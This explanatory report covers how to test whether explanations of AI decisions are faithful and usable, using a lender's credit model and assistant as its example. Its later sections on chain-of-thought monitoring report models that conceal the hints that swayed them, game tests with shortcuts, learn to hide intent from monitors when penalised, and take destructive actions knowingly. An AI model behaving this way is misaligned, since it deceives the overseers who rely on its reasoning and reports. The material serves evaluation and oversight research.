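The deletion test removes features in order of importance, largest attribution first, and reruns the model after each removal. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly. *RISE* (2018) scores the test by the area under the resulting curve. With d features, and xₖ for the input without its top k features, the area is

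(1/d) · Σ ½ · [ s(xₖ₋₁) + s(xₖ) ], summed over k = 1, …, d

where s is the model's output for the decision in question, and a smaller area is better. In the lender's two-feature example, removing the debt ratio first takes the risk from 20% to 12% and then 8%, an area of 13. Removing income first gives 20%, 14% and 8%, an area of 14, so the test supports ranking the ratio first. The insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the most important features first, so a larger area is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives a plain reading of the score: a deletion area of 0.27 for a photo of an albatross means that about 27% of the pixels have to go before the classifier completely loses the bird.

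Deleting features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photo with thousands of grey pixels or an applicant with an average income and an extreme debt ratio. The output may then change because the input is strange, even if the removed feature carried little information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. One network's accuracy on ImageNet photos fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. Networks they trained on photos altered in this way reached 63.53%, so enough information remained for a fairly accurate classifier, and most of the drop came from the unfamiliar inputs.

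The results also depend on what replaces the removed features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to this choice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a strict position, counting an attribution as faithful only if the model's training covered the altered inputs that define it. The lender could meet this condition by training its model on some applications with missing figures. It should also use different replacement rules for the attribution and the test, because sharing one biases the test in the method's favour.

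Two simpler tests remove features in a single step. Let R be the set of features that the explanation names. Comprehensiveness is s(x) minus the output without R, and it should be large. Sufficiency is s(x) minus the output with only R, and it should be small. Suppose the risk is 20% if income is low or the debt ratio is high, and 8% otherwise, and an applicant has both problems. An explanation that names only income gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, because low income alone keeps the risk at 20%. It also gets the worst comprehensiveness score, 0, because the high debt ratio keeps the risk at 20% without it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests and infidelity, described below, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They consider a faithfulness requirement incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. In this example, it is true that the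 applicant's low income was enough for a refusal, but false that a better income would have led to approval.

Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) deals with the unfamiliar inputs. The tester removes the t% of features that the explanation method ranks highest from every training and test case, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy A(t). The method passes if A(t) is clearly lower than the accuracy after random removal. On three large image datasets, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better.

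ROAR's weakness is that it examines a new model. If the lender removes income and retrains, the new model can rely on the debt ratio and lose almost no accuracy, so income looks unimportant even if the original model depended on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until the tester has removed every redundant feature. The retrained model also gains a clue that the original never had, because the positions of the missing pixels can themselves be informative, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out.

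Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more damaging problem. Blurring an attribution map can improve its ROAR score, even though the blurring doesn't use the model and so cannot add any information about it. The score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blurring and in 74 with another. With blurred maps, ROAR removes whole patches, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. On a set of bird photos, deleting one random rectangle covering half the image cut retrained accuracy to 28%, against 71% for the same number of random pixels. The poor results for plain gradients may therefore partly reflect how scattered their maps are.

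Infidelity compares the change that the attributions predict with the change that occurs:

INFD = E[ ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

The vector I describes a change to the input, φ·I is the predicted fall in output, and E is the average over the changes the tester chooses. A lower value is better. In the simplest version, I has a 1 for each feature the tester makes unknown and a 0 for the rest. The table applies this to the lender's example and adds a rival explanation with attributions of 8 and 6.

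| Made unknown | Actual fall | SHAP (7 and 5) predicts | Rival (8 and 6) predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Income | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Both | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.67 | 1.33 |

SHAP has the lower error in this case. But if the tester only removes one feature at a time, the other explanation has an error of 0 and SHAP has an error of 1. An infidelity score therefore means little without a list of the changes used to compute it, and those changes, like deletion, can produce unrealistic inputs.

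Randomising the model's weights checks for a cruder fault. The tester explains a set of cases, replaces the weights with random numbers, explains the cases again and computes the rank correlation between the two sets of attributions. A correlation near 1 is a failure, because the explanation barely changed when the weights did. With trees, the lender could shuffle the numbers at the end points. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same picture after randomisation. Such pictures can look convincing because they trace the edges of objects in the photo. Passing is weak evidence that an explanation matches the model, because a method that assigned attributions at random would pass too.

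The tester can also plant a known cause and check whether it appears in the explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a benchmark of this kind, with models whose correct attributions follow from their construction. The lender could copy its model, add a rule that raises the risk by 10 points for applications from one branch, and measure the error |φ − φ*| between the reported attribution φ and the correct one φ*. The value of φ* depends on the reference. If the reference is the average risk and 5% of applicants use that branch, the rule raises the reference by 0.5 points, so φ* is 9.5 for those applicants and −0.5 for everyone else.

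The lender has to make sure that the model uses the planted cause. If the cause is only in the training data, the model may learn a correlated feature instead, and a faithful explanation would then fail the test. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The observational attributions recovered more of the 40 genes because they assigned importance to genes that the model had not used. A planted rule is also simpler than most of what a model learns, so a method that explains the rule correctly may not explain the rest correctly.

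### Disagreement between methods

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem", in which attribution methods explain the same prediction differently. According to Sarpong and Commey, that study compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between their explanations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, and the methods may measure different things. But it lets a lender choose whichever explanation is hardest to contest. To prevent this, the lender should choose the method, reference group and test before seeing any results and record its reasons.

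*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values with measured effects for 116 features inside a language model, by directly changing each feature's strength. The size of a feature's SHAP value was only weakly related to the size of its effect, with correlations of 0.256 for a linear classifier built on the features and 0.279 for a neural one. The sign of the SHAP value did not significantly predict the direction of the effect. The linear classifier's own weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.410. Features inside a language model are very different from loan data, so these correlations don't estimate how faithful SHAP would be for the lender's model, but they give the lender a reason to measure it.

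### What attributions cannot establish

Some inferences from attributions fail however carefully the lender computes the attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

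The theorem concerns someone who looks only at the attributions and wants to tell two kinds of model behaviour near a case apart, for instance whether the risk rises or falls with income. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the other is present, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

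specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, with 50% for each, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

A model with income as its only feature shows why. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the whole gap between the applicant's predicted risk of 20% and the average of 8%, which is 12 points. The attribution stays at 12 points whether predicted risk falls, stays level or rises at incomes just above the applicant's, as long as the average over all applicants remains 8%. The applicant therefore can't use it to work out how a slightly higher income would change the prediction.

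The proof assumes that the reference data include cases outside the neighbourhood, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with a suitable shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Most attribution methods give the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it. The plain gradient is reliable for extremely small changes. The formal condition refers to continuous functions, so it does not cover boosted trees, but the income example also works with a step function.

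Because a worst-case result may not apply to models produced by real training, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions revealed the better direction to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

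Given these results, a positive attribution for income does not imply that more income raises the risk, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect. The theorem does not invalidate attributions as a way of dividing up a gap. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) claims a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributions for whole groups. The lender could report one figure for "affordability", covering income and the debt ratio. This avoids an arbitrary split but gives the applicant less information about what to change.

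Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and querying the model directly instead. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The lender's trees need far fewer runs because their output changes only at split points. If the 800 trees have 60 split points on income and 70 on the debt ratio, at most 131 runs show what the model would decide at every possible income, with the ratio adjusted to match and everything else unchanged.

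### Models that are their own explanation

Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. An additive model is the usual example for tabular data:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

Each function fⱼ is a curve that depends on one feature. The lender could build such a model by restricting each boosted tree to one feature, then adding all the trees for income into one curve, all the trees for the debt ratio into another, and so on. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) works in much the same way but also allows selected pairs of features.

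Suppose the model starts from a score of −2.44, which corresponds to a risk of 8%. An applicant's income adds 0.65 and the debt ratio adds 0.41, giving −1.38, or a risk of 20%. The model calculates the score by adding these terms, so the lender needs no deletion test to show that they determined it. The lender only has to check that the letter reports them correctly, including when an assistant writes the letter.

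Size still needs testing. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) counted the conditions a reviewer would have to inspect. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, an EBM had about 12,600 conditions, while XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, had about 1,480. The EBM's count is high because its curves consist of many small steps, and each step counts. On a dataset with 178 features, its count rose to about 145,000. This measure penalizes additive models heavily, since a person can take in a curve with 400 steps at a glance if it is drawn as a chart. Krishnamoorthy notes that the counts reflect workload, not how hard each condition is to understand. A better test for the lender would be to give loan officers the charts and ask them to work out the scores of a few applicants.

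The features have to be readable too. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that even a linear or additive model may not be interpretable if hundreds of features matter or if the features mean nothing to the reader. A reader can understand "debt payments as a share of income", but probably not the logarithm of a ratio of two credit-bureau scores.

Correlated features remain a problem because model multiplicity affects additive models too, and a retrained model may give an applicant a different main reason. The curves also need a reference point for judging whether a term is large. If barely approved applicants typically get 0.60 from income and 0.05 from the debt ratio, the refused applicant, with 0.65 and 0.41, differs from them mainly in the debt ratio, even though income has the larger term.

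## Testing whether people can use the explanation

A letter that correctly lists the terms of an additive model is faithful to the model. But a loan officer who reads "annual income: +0.65" may think the plus sign favours the applicant, when it means income raised the predicted risk. An applicant may read the line correctly and still not know what to do about it. Faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model, so they can't detect either problem.

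Asking readers whether they are satisfied doesn't reliably detect these problems either. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's financial regulator, reports an experiment in which 8,860 adults judged five invented credit decisions, three of them wrong. Some people saw only a list of the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants. Others saw which factors the algorithm used, how much each counted and the exact decision rule. People who saw the rule were more likely than those who saw the list to find the information sufficient (78% against 62%) and were more confident about challenging a wrong decision, but they judged fewer of the decisions correctly (75% against 82%).

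Seeing the rule harmed people's judgement most when the rule itself was at fault. In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant earning £180,000 solely because of past debt collection accounts. Of the people who saw the list, 77% challenged the refusal, compared with 59% of those who saw the rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule may have checked whether the algorithm followed it instead of whether it made sense. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it conflicted with their own prediction of missed payments, so some people who accepted the refusal may just have been cautious. Caution doesn't explain the gap, though, because the researchers assigned the explanations at random.

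### Comprehension questions and simulation

Comprehension questions are the cheapest way to test an explanation with people. The tester shows the explanation and might ask which factor counted most, or whether a lower debt ratio would raise or lower the risk. A few dozen readers are enough to reveal that many misread the plus sign. But readers can often copy the answer from the page. In the UK trial, 85% of the people who saw the rule could name the most important factor, compared with 67% of those who saw the list, but the rule group was still worse at spotting bad decisions.

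Simulation tests are harder to pass by copying. A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. In forward simulation, people study some explained cases and then predict the model's output for others. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case with its output and explanation, then predict what the model would do if the case changed in a stated way. For example, an officer might have to predict whether the model would approve a refused applicant if their income were €30,500, which an attribution alone doesn't show.

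Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took both tests from an earlier proposal and added controls. Participants predicted the model's outputs first without explanations, then with them. In the forward test, participants saw explanations only for cases they weren't tested on, because an explanation such as LIME's can give away the output. Half of the model's outputs in the test were wrong, so guessing the true answer didn't help. Without this control, an officer who knows lending could score about 95% on the lender's model without learning anything about it.

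The participants were 32 students with some training in computing or statistics, who made 2,166 predictions about film reviews and census records. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points from about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. Explanations based on a similar typical case raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points from about 63%, with an interval of 1 to 18. No other method had a clear effect. Either gain could be due to chance, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons by sorting the same responses in two ways, and about one would be expected to reach significance even if no method worked. No participant took the test twice without explanations, so practice may have contributed to the gains, but accuracy barely changed with several methods, which suggests that practice had little effect.

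Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with an accuracy change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so there was no clear link between liking an explanation and being able to use it. On the census records, a combination of four methods received one of the highest ratings but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

Software can screen out poor explanations before anyone recruits participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained an algorithm to answer the test questions from the explanations and found that it did relatively well with explanations that people could also use. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested AI models as substitutes for human readers. A program's success is weak evidence that people can use an explanation, because people forget what they read and lose patience. Failure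 is more informative, since it suggests that the explanation may not contain the answer.

### Decision studies and appropriate reliance

Decision studies are the most expensive design because people have to do the actual task, such as upholding or overturning refusals. One group sees the model's advice alone, and another sees the advice with an explanation. A third group works unaided, which shows whether the model helps at all. This third group is the wrong baseline for judging the explanation because, as *Beyond Proxy Metrics* points out, comparing explained advice with no advice measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation.

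The aim is appropriate reliance: accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. In a hypothetical trial, the lender's officers review 100 files, and the model's advice is correct on 80.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
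| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 5 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 77 |

The explanation raises acceptance of correct advice from 80% to 90%, and acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 75%. Total accuracy hardly moves, although the officers have become much worse at catching the model's mistakes. For a choice between approving and declining,

accuracy = a · A_c + (1 − a) · (1 − A_w)

where a is the share of advice that is correct, and A_c and A_w are the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice. The result therefore depends on the mix of files. If half the advice were wrong, the same behaviour would cut accuracy from 70% to 57.5%. Many experiments do include far more wrong advice than people meet at work, so a tester should report the two acceptance rates separately.

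Real studies have found similar patterns. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more often, largely when it was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. The form of the explanation can matter too. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% with a feature-based one and 70.9% with one that predicted outcomes. An overall gain in appropriate reliance can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised it by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no sign that they helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

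### What the experiments found

People don't necessarily make better decisions with a model they can simulate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first two experiments, the model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions.

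People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. The published test statistics imply a lead of roughly 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate. The model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and people who saw a formula corrected this less than people who saw none, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

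That last difference disappeared when participants estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model, and largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula's numbers distracted people from the apartment. The effect of estimating first complicates the staged design in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which usefully separates the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation within the same decision. A study that asks people for their own judgement first may get better results than a lender whose officers see the score straight away.

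On average, adding explanations to a system's advice improves people's performance only slightly. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 33 studies of classification tasks. Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over advice alone, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is 0.9 points. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05, which could be due to chance. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effect.

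One reason may be that participants rarely find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared human-AI teams with the better of the human or the AI alone. Teams given explanations but no feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse. Teams given both did 0.30 better, but this estimate rests on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Feedback is also hard to provide in lending, because a default may take years and a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The lender could instead let officers practise on old loans whose outcome it knows.

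Explanations have helped loan evaluators in field experiments, which are closer to the lender's situation. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with Lu, evaluators who saw the factors didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they tended to do so where the factors seemed to contradict one another. This reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators made better decisions when they had both plentiful information and explanations.

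Some of these differences may arise because explanations vary in how much they add to what readers already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts. They did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little that readers didn't already know. An officer who already has the applicant's income and debt ratio on screen gains little from seeing them again, but would gain from learning that the model received a monthly income of €2,800 when the payslip shows €3,800.

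### A trial with the lender's loan officers

The lender requires officers to catch 15 percentage points more planted data errors with the explanation than without it. The test should include both new and experienced officers who review contested refusals, working with their usual documents and time limits. It should use past applications, some with a misread figure and some without, so that an officer who flags every file also raises false alarms.

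The requirement tests only for data errors, so the lender's officers could meet it and still overlook bad decision logic. In the UK trial, no explanation changed the detection of wrong data by more than about 2 points, but all the more detailed ones made people worse at spotting bad logic. A second set of files, in which the data are right but the model leaves out an important factor, would test for this.

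The number of planted errors needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that officers catch without and with the explanation. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 50% to 65%, n is 167.

This assumes independent judgements, but one officer's judgements are correlated because a careful officer catches more errors of every kind. If each officer judges m planted errors and the correlation between those judgements is ρ, the lender has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 errors per officer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs 25 officers.

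A lender with only 20 officers can have each of them work both with and without explanations, on different files. Half the officers start with explanations and half without. Differences in how careful the officers are then largely cancel out. If the explanation helps all officers about equally, 150 planted errors per condition are enough, or about eight per officer in each condition. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) registered an experiment of this kind that gives every loan officer five treatments. However, officers may apply what they learned from explained files to later unexplained ones, and Haag excluded such designs partly for that reason.

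If this trial measured a gain of exactly 15 points, the confidence interval would run from about 5 to 25. That would be good evidence that the explanation helps, but not that the true gain reaches 15 points, so the requirement should specify which the lender has to show. Detecting an effect as small as Haag's average would take about 1,900 people in each group. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022) recruited six loan officers for a study of interfaces for investigating fairness, which is enough people to identify a confusing label but too few to measure a 15-point gain.

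Crowd workers are much easier to recruit, and they are reasonable stand-ins for applicants, who are also mostly laypeople, but they are less suitable as stand-ins for officers. An officer may recognise an implausible debt figure that a crowd worker would accept, or may already know everything in the explanation, so the explanation could have a larger or smaller effect on officers than on crowd workers. Experience with the work also gives people a view of their own ability. In two experiments with domain experts, *Knowing (Not) to Know* found that explanations of an AI's overall logic helped the experts judge how well they could do a task themselves, and therefore when to delegate it.

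Crowd workers also have different incentives from loan officers: a crowd worker may earn a few pence per correct answer, while an officer may have a sales target and be held responsible for bad loans. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal a penalty for non-White or female borrowers. The lender should therefore let officers choose whether to open the explanation in at least part of the trial, and record how often they do.

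## Checking the reasons that language models give

Unlike a set of decision trees, a language model can describe its own decisions in plain words. It can write out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or give reasons afterwards if asked. The lender's assistant, for example, writes out its reasoning about which payslip figures count as income, and if an officer asks why it left out an applicant's overtime pay, it replies that the overtime was irregular.

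Neither text is guaranteed to report what caused the answer. The model produces an explanation like any other text, by predicting likely words, and "the overtime was irregular" is likely text whatever the cause was. The reply may therefore be a justification rather than the rationale. Reasoning that comes before the answer is more likely to be a rationale, because the model takes its earlier words as input when it produces later ones.

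*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which that reasoning can still be unfaithful, and no single test catches all three. The model may settle on an answer straight from the prompt and then write reasons that fit it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, although the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in the choice and order of words, a practice called steganography.

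### Planting a hint

Testers use the hint test to find influences that a model's reasoning leaves out. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The score is the share of switched answers for which it does.

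The AI company Anthropic used six kinds of hint in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training that rewarded results made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

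Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints in the text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These higher figures don't show that models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the criterion for disclosure was broader and the model may have changed. The measured rate also depends on the judging method. Young's main judge, another language model, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure started with a keyword search and accepted any matching mention. On the same responses to hints about a professor's opinion, the judge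 found 53.9% disclosure and the second procedure found 97.3%. A contract that requires "90% disclosure" therefore has to specify the hints and the judging method.

Models were least likely to disclose a hint about their own supposed earlier answer (35.5%). Loan files often contain something similar, so the lender could test the assistant by adding a note saying that it left out the applicant's overtime last time. Suppose the lender does this in 200 files where the assistant had counted the overtime. The assistant now leaves it out in 60 files, and its reasoning mentions the note in 42 of those, or 70%. But the assistant's output varies between runs, and if it would have left out the overtime in 5% of the files anyway, chance accounts for about ten of the 60 changes. If the reasoning mentions the note in none of those ten, the disclosure rate for the 50 changes caused by the note is 84%. For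 this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness.

Once the tester has allowed for chance, a model's failure to mention the hint is strong evidence that its stated reasoning left out a cause. Mentioning the hint is weaker evidence that the reasoning is complete, because a model that mentions a planted note may still not mention the applicant's postcode. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with no hints added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and changes its reasoning to support each answer.

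Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the models were prompted only to select an option and a short answer leaves out most things. A refusal letter is answer text, so good results for the assistant's reasoning don't show that its letters would do as well.

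### Cutting or altering the reasoning

The tester can also edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the assistant averages two months' pay of €2,900 and €2,700 and records €2,800. The tester changes the second figure in the reasoning to €2,300 and lets the assistant continue from there. If it records €2,600, it used the written figure. If it still records €2,800, it may have settled on the answer before writing the steps, or it may have gone back to the payslip and corrected the error. An unchanged answer therefore suggests but does not prove that the assistant did not use the written reasoning to reach its answer.

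Changing a model's written reasoning often leaves its answer unchanged. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which models reached the correct answer even after testers stopped the reasoning early or inserted errors. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites newer work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, which would make the written steps more trustworthy for a hard calculation than for an easy yes-or-no question.

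Newer models need written reasoning less often. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded". Google DeepMind finds the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than that of past models, though still legible and informative.

A changed answer shows that the text affected the answer, but not that the model uses the words in the sense a reader would. Testers check for hidden content by rewording the reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse at the task, the exact wording was carrying information that a reader would miss. OpenAI has seen no evidence of such hidden reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, although it found that models of this class could evade its monitors when testers told them to.

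An assistant can pass the alteration test and fail the hint test on the same file. The planted note might lead it to leave out the overtime and then average the remaining pay exactly as its written reasoning describes. Every step of that reasoning then affects the result, but the reasoning doesn't mention the note that led to the lower income figure.

### Predicting what the model will do next

If an explanation gives the real grounds for a decision, it should help a reader predict the decision in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore turned counterfactual simulation into a score for faithfulness, with language models as the readers. The second case differs from the first in one or two features, and each reader predicts the model's answer to it without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the shares of correct predictions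 without and with the explanation, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so it scores 30%. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it lowered accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, including census records from which the models had to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This is good evidence that models' explanations draw on some information about their own behaviour that an outsider lacks.

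But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In a question about a car that must hit one of two groups, GPT-5.2 let the car go straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men. On the census records, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two cases differed in education, but no more common when they differed in sex or race. The models' explanations were apparently worst for the features that mattered most to the task.

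Correlated features weaken this test too. Mayne and colleagues took their second cases from real data. This keeps the cases realistic, but related features vary together, so an explanation that names the wrong feature can still predict well. *Position* (2026) describes a more targeted check that builds the altered case from the factors cited as decisive in the reasoning.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the dataset, so a lender can't rely on someone else's test. Suppliers' documents aren't enough either, since Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

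### When training penalises the reasoning

Developers read chains of thought partly to catch models that take shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, reports that a weaker OpenAI model could catch a stronger one doing this, and that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. Developers can also penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning reveals a shortcut. OpenAI found that light use of this penalty made its agents more capable and better aligned. When the penalty was applied strongly enough, however, the models learned to hide their intent, as the blog post *The Most Forbidden Technique* recounts.

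Google later did this by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

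Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that the run was small and was not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words related to such shortcuts appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

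In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although two runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models. The lender could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by training its assistant never to mention an applicant's postcode in its reasoning. The assistant may then still use the postcode without mentioning it.

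### Looking inside the model

All the tests above use the model's text. Researchers can also examine its internal activity, the numbers that the model computes for each piece of text it processes. For example, they can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise from these numbers when the model is representing a particular idea, such as "this is a test". They can then weaken the pattern that the probe detects and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

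Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports a similar result, in a passage quoted on Hacker News. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and analysis of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time "that these actions are transgressive". Without that analysis, an investigator might have attributed the actions to honest mistakes. The passage also says that the model's awareness of being tested does not always appear in its written reasoning.

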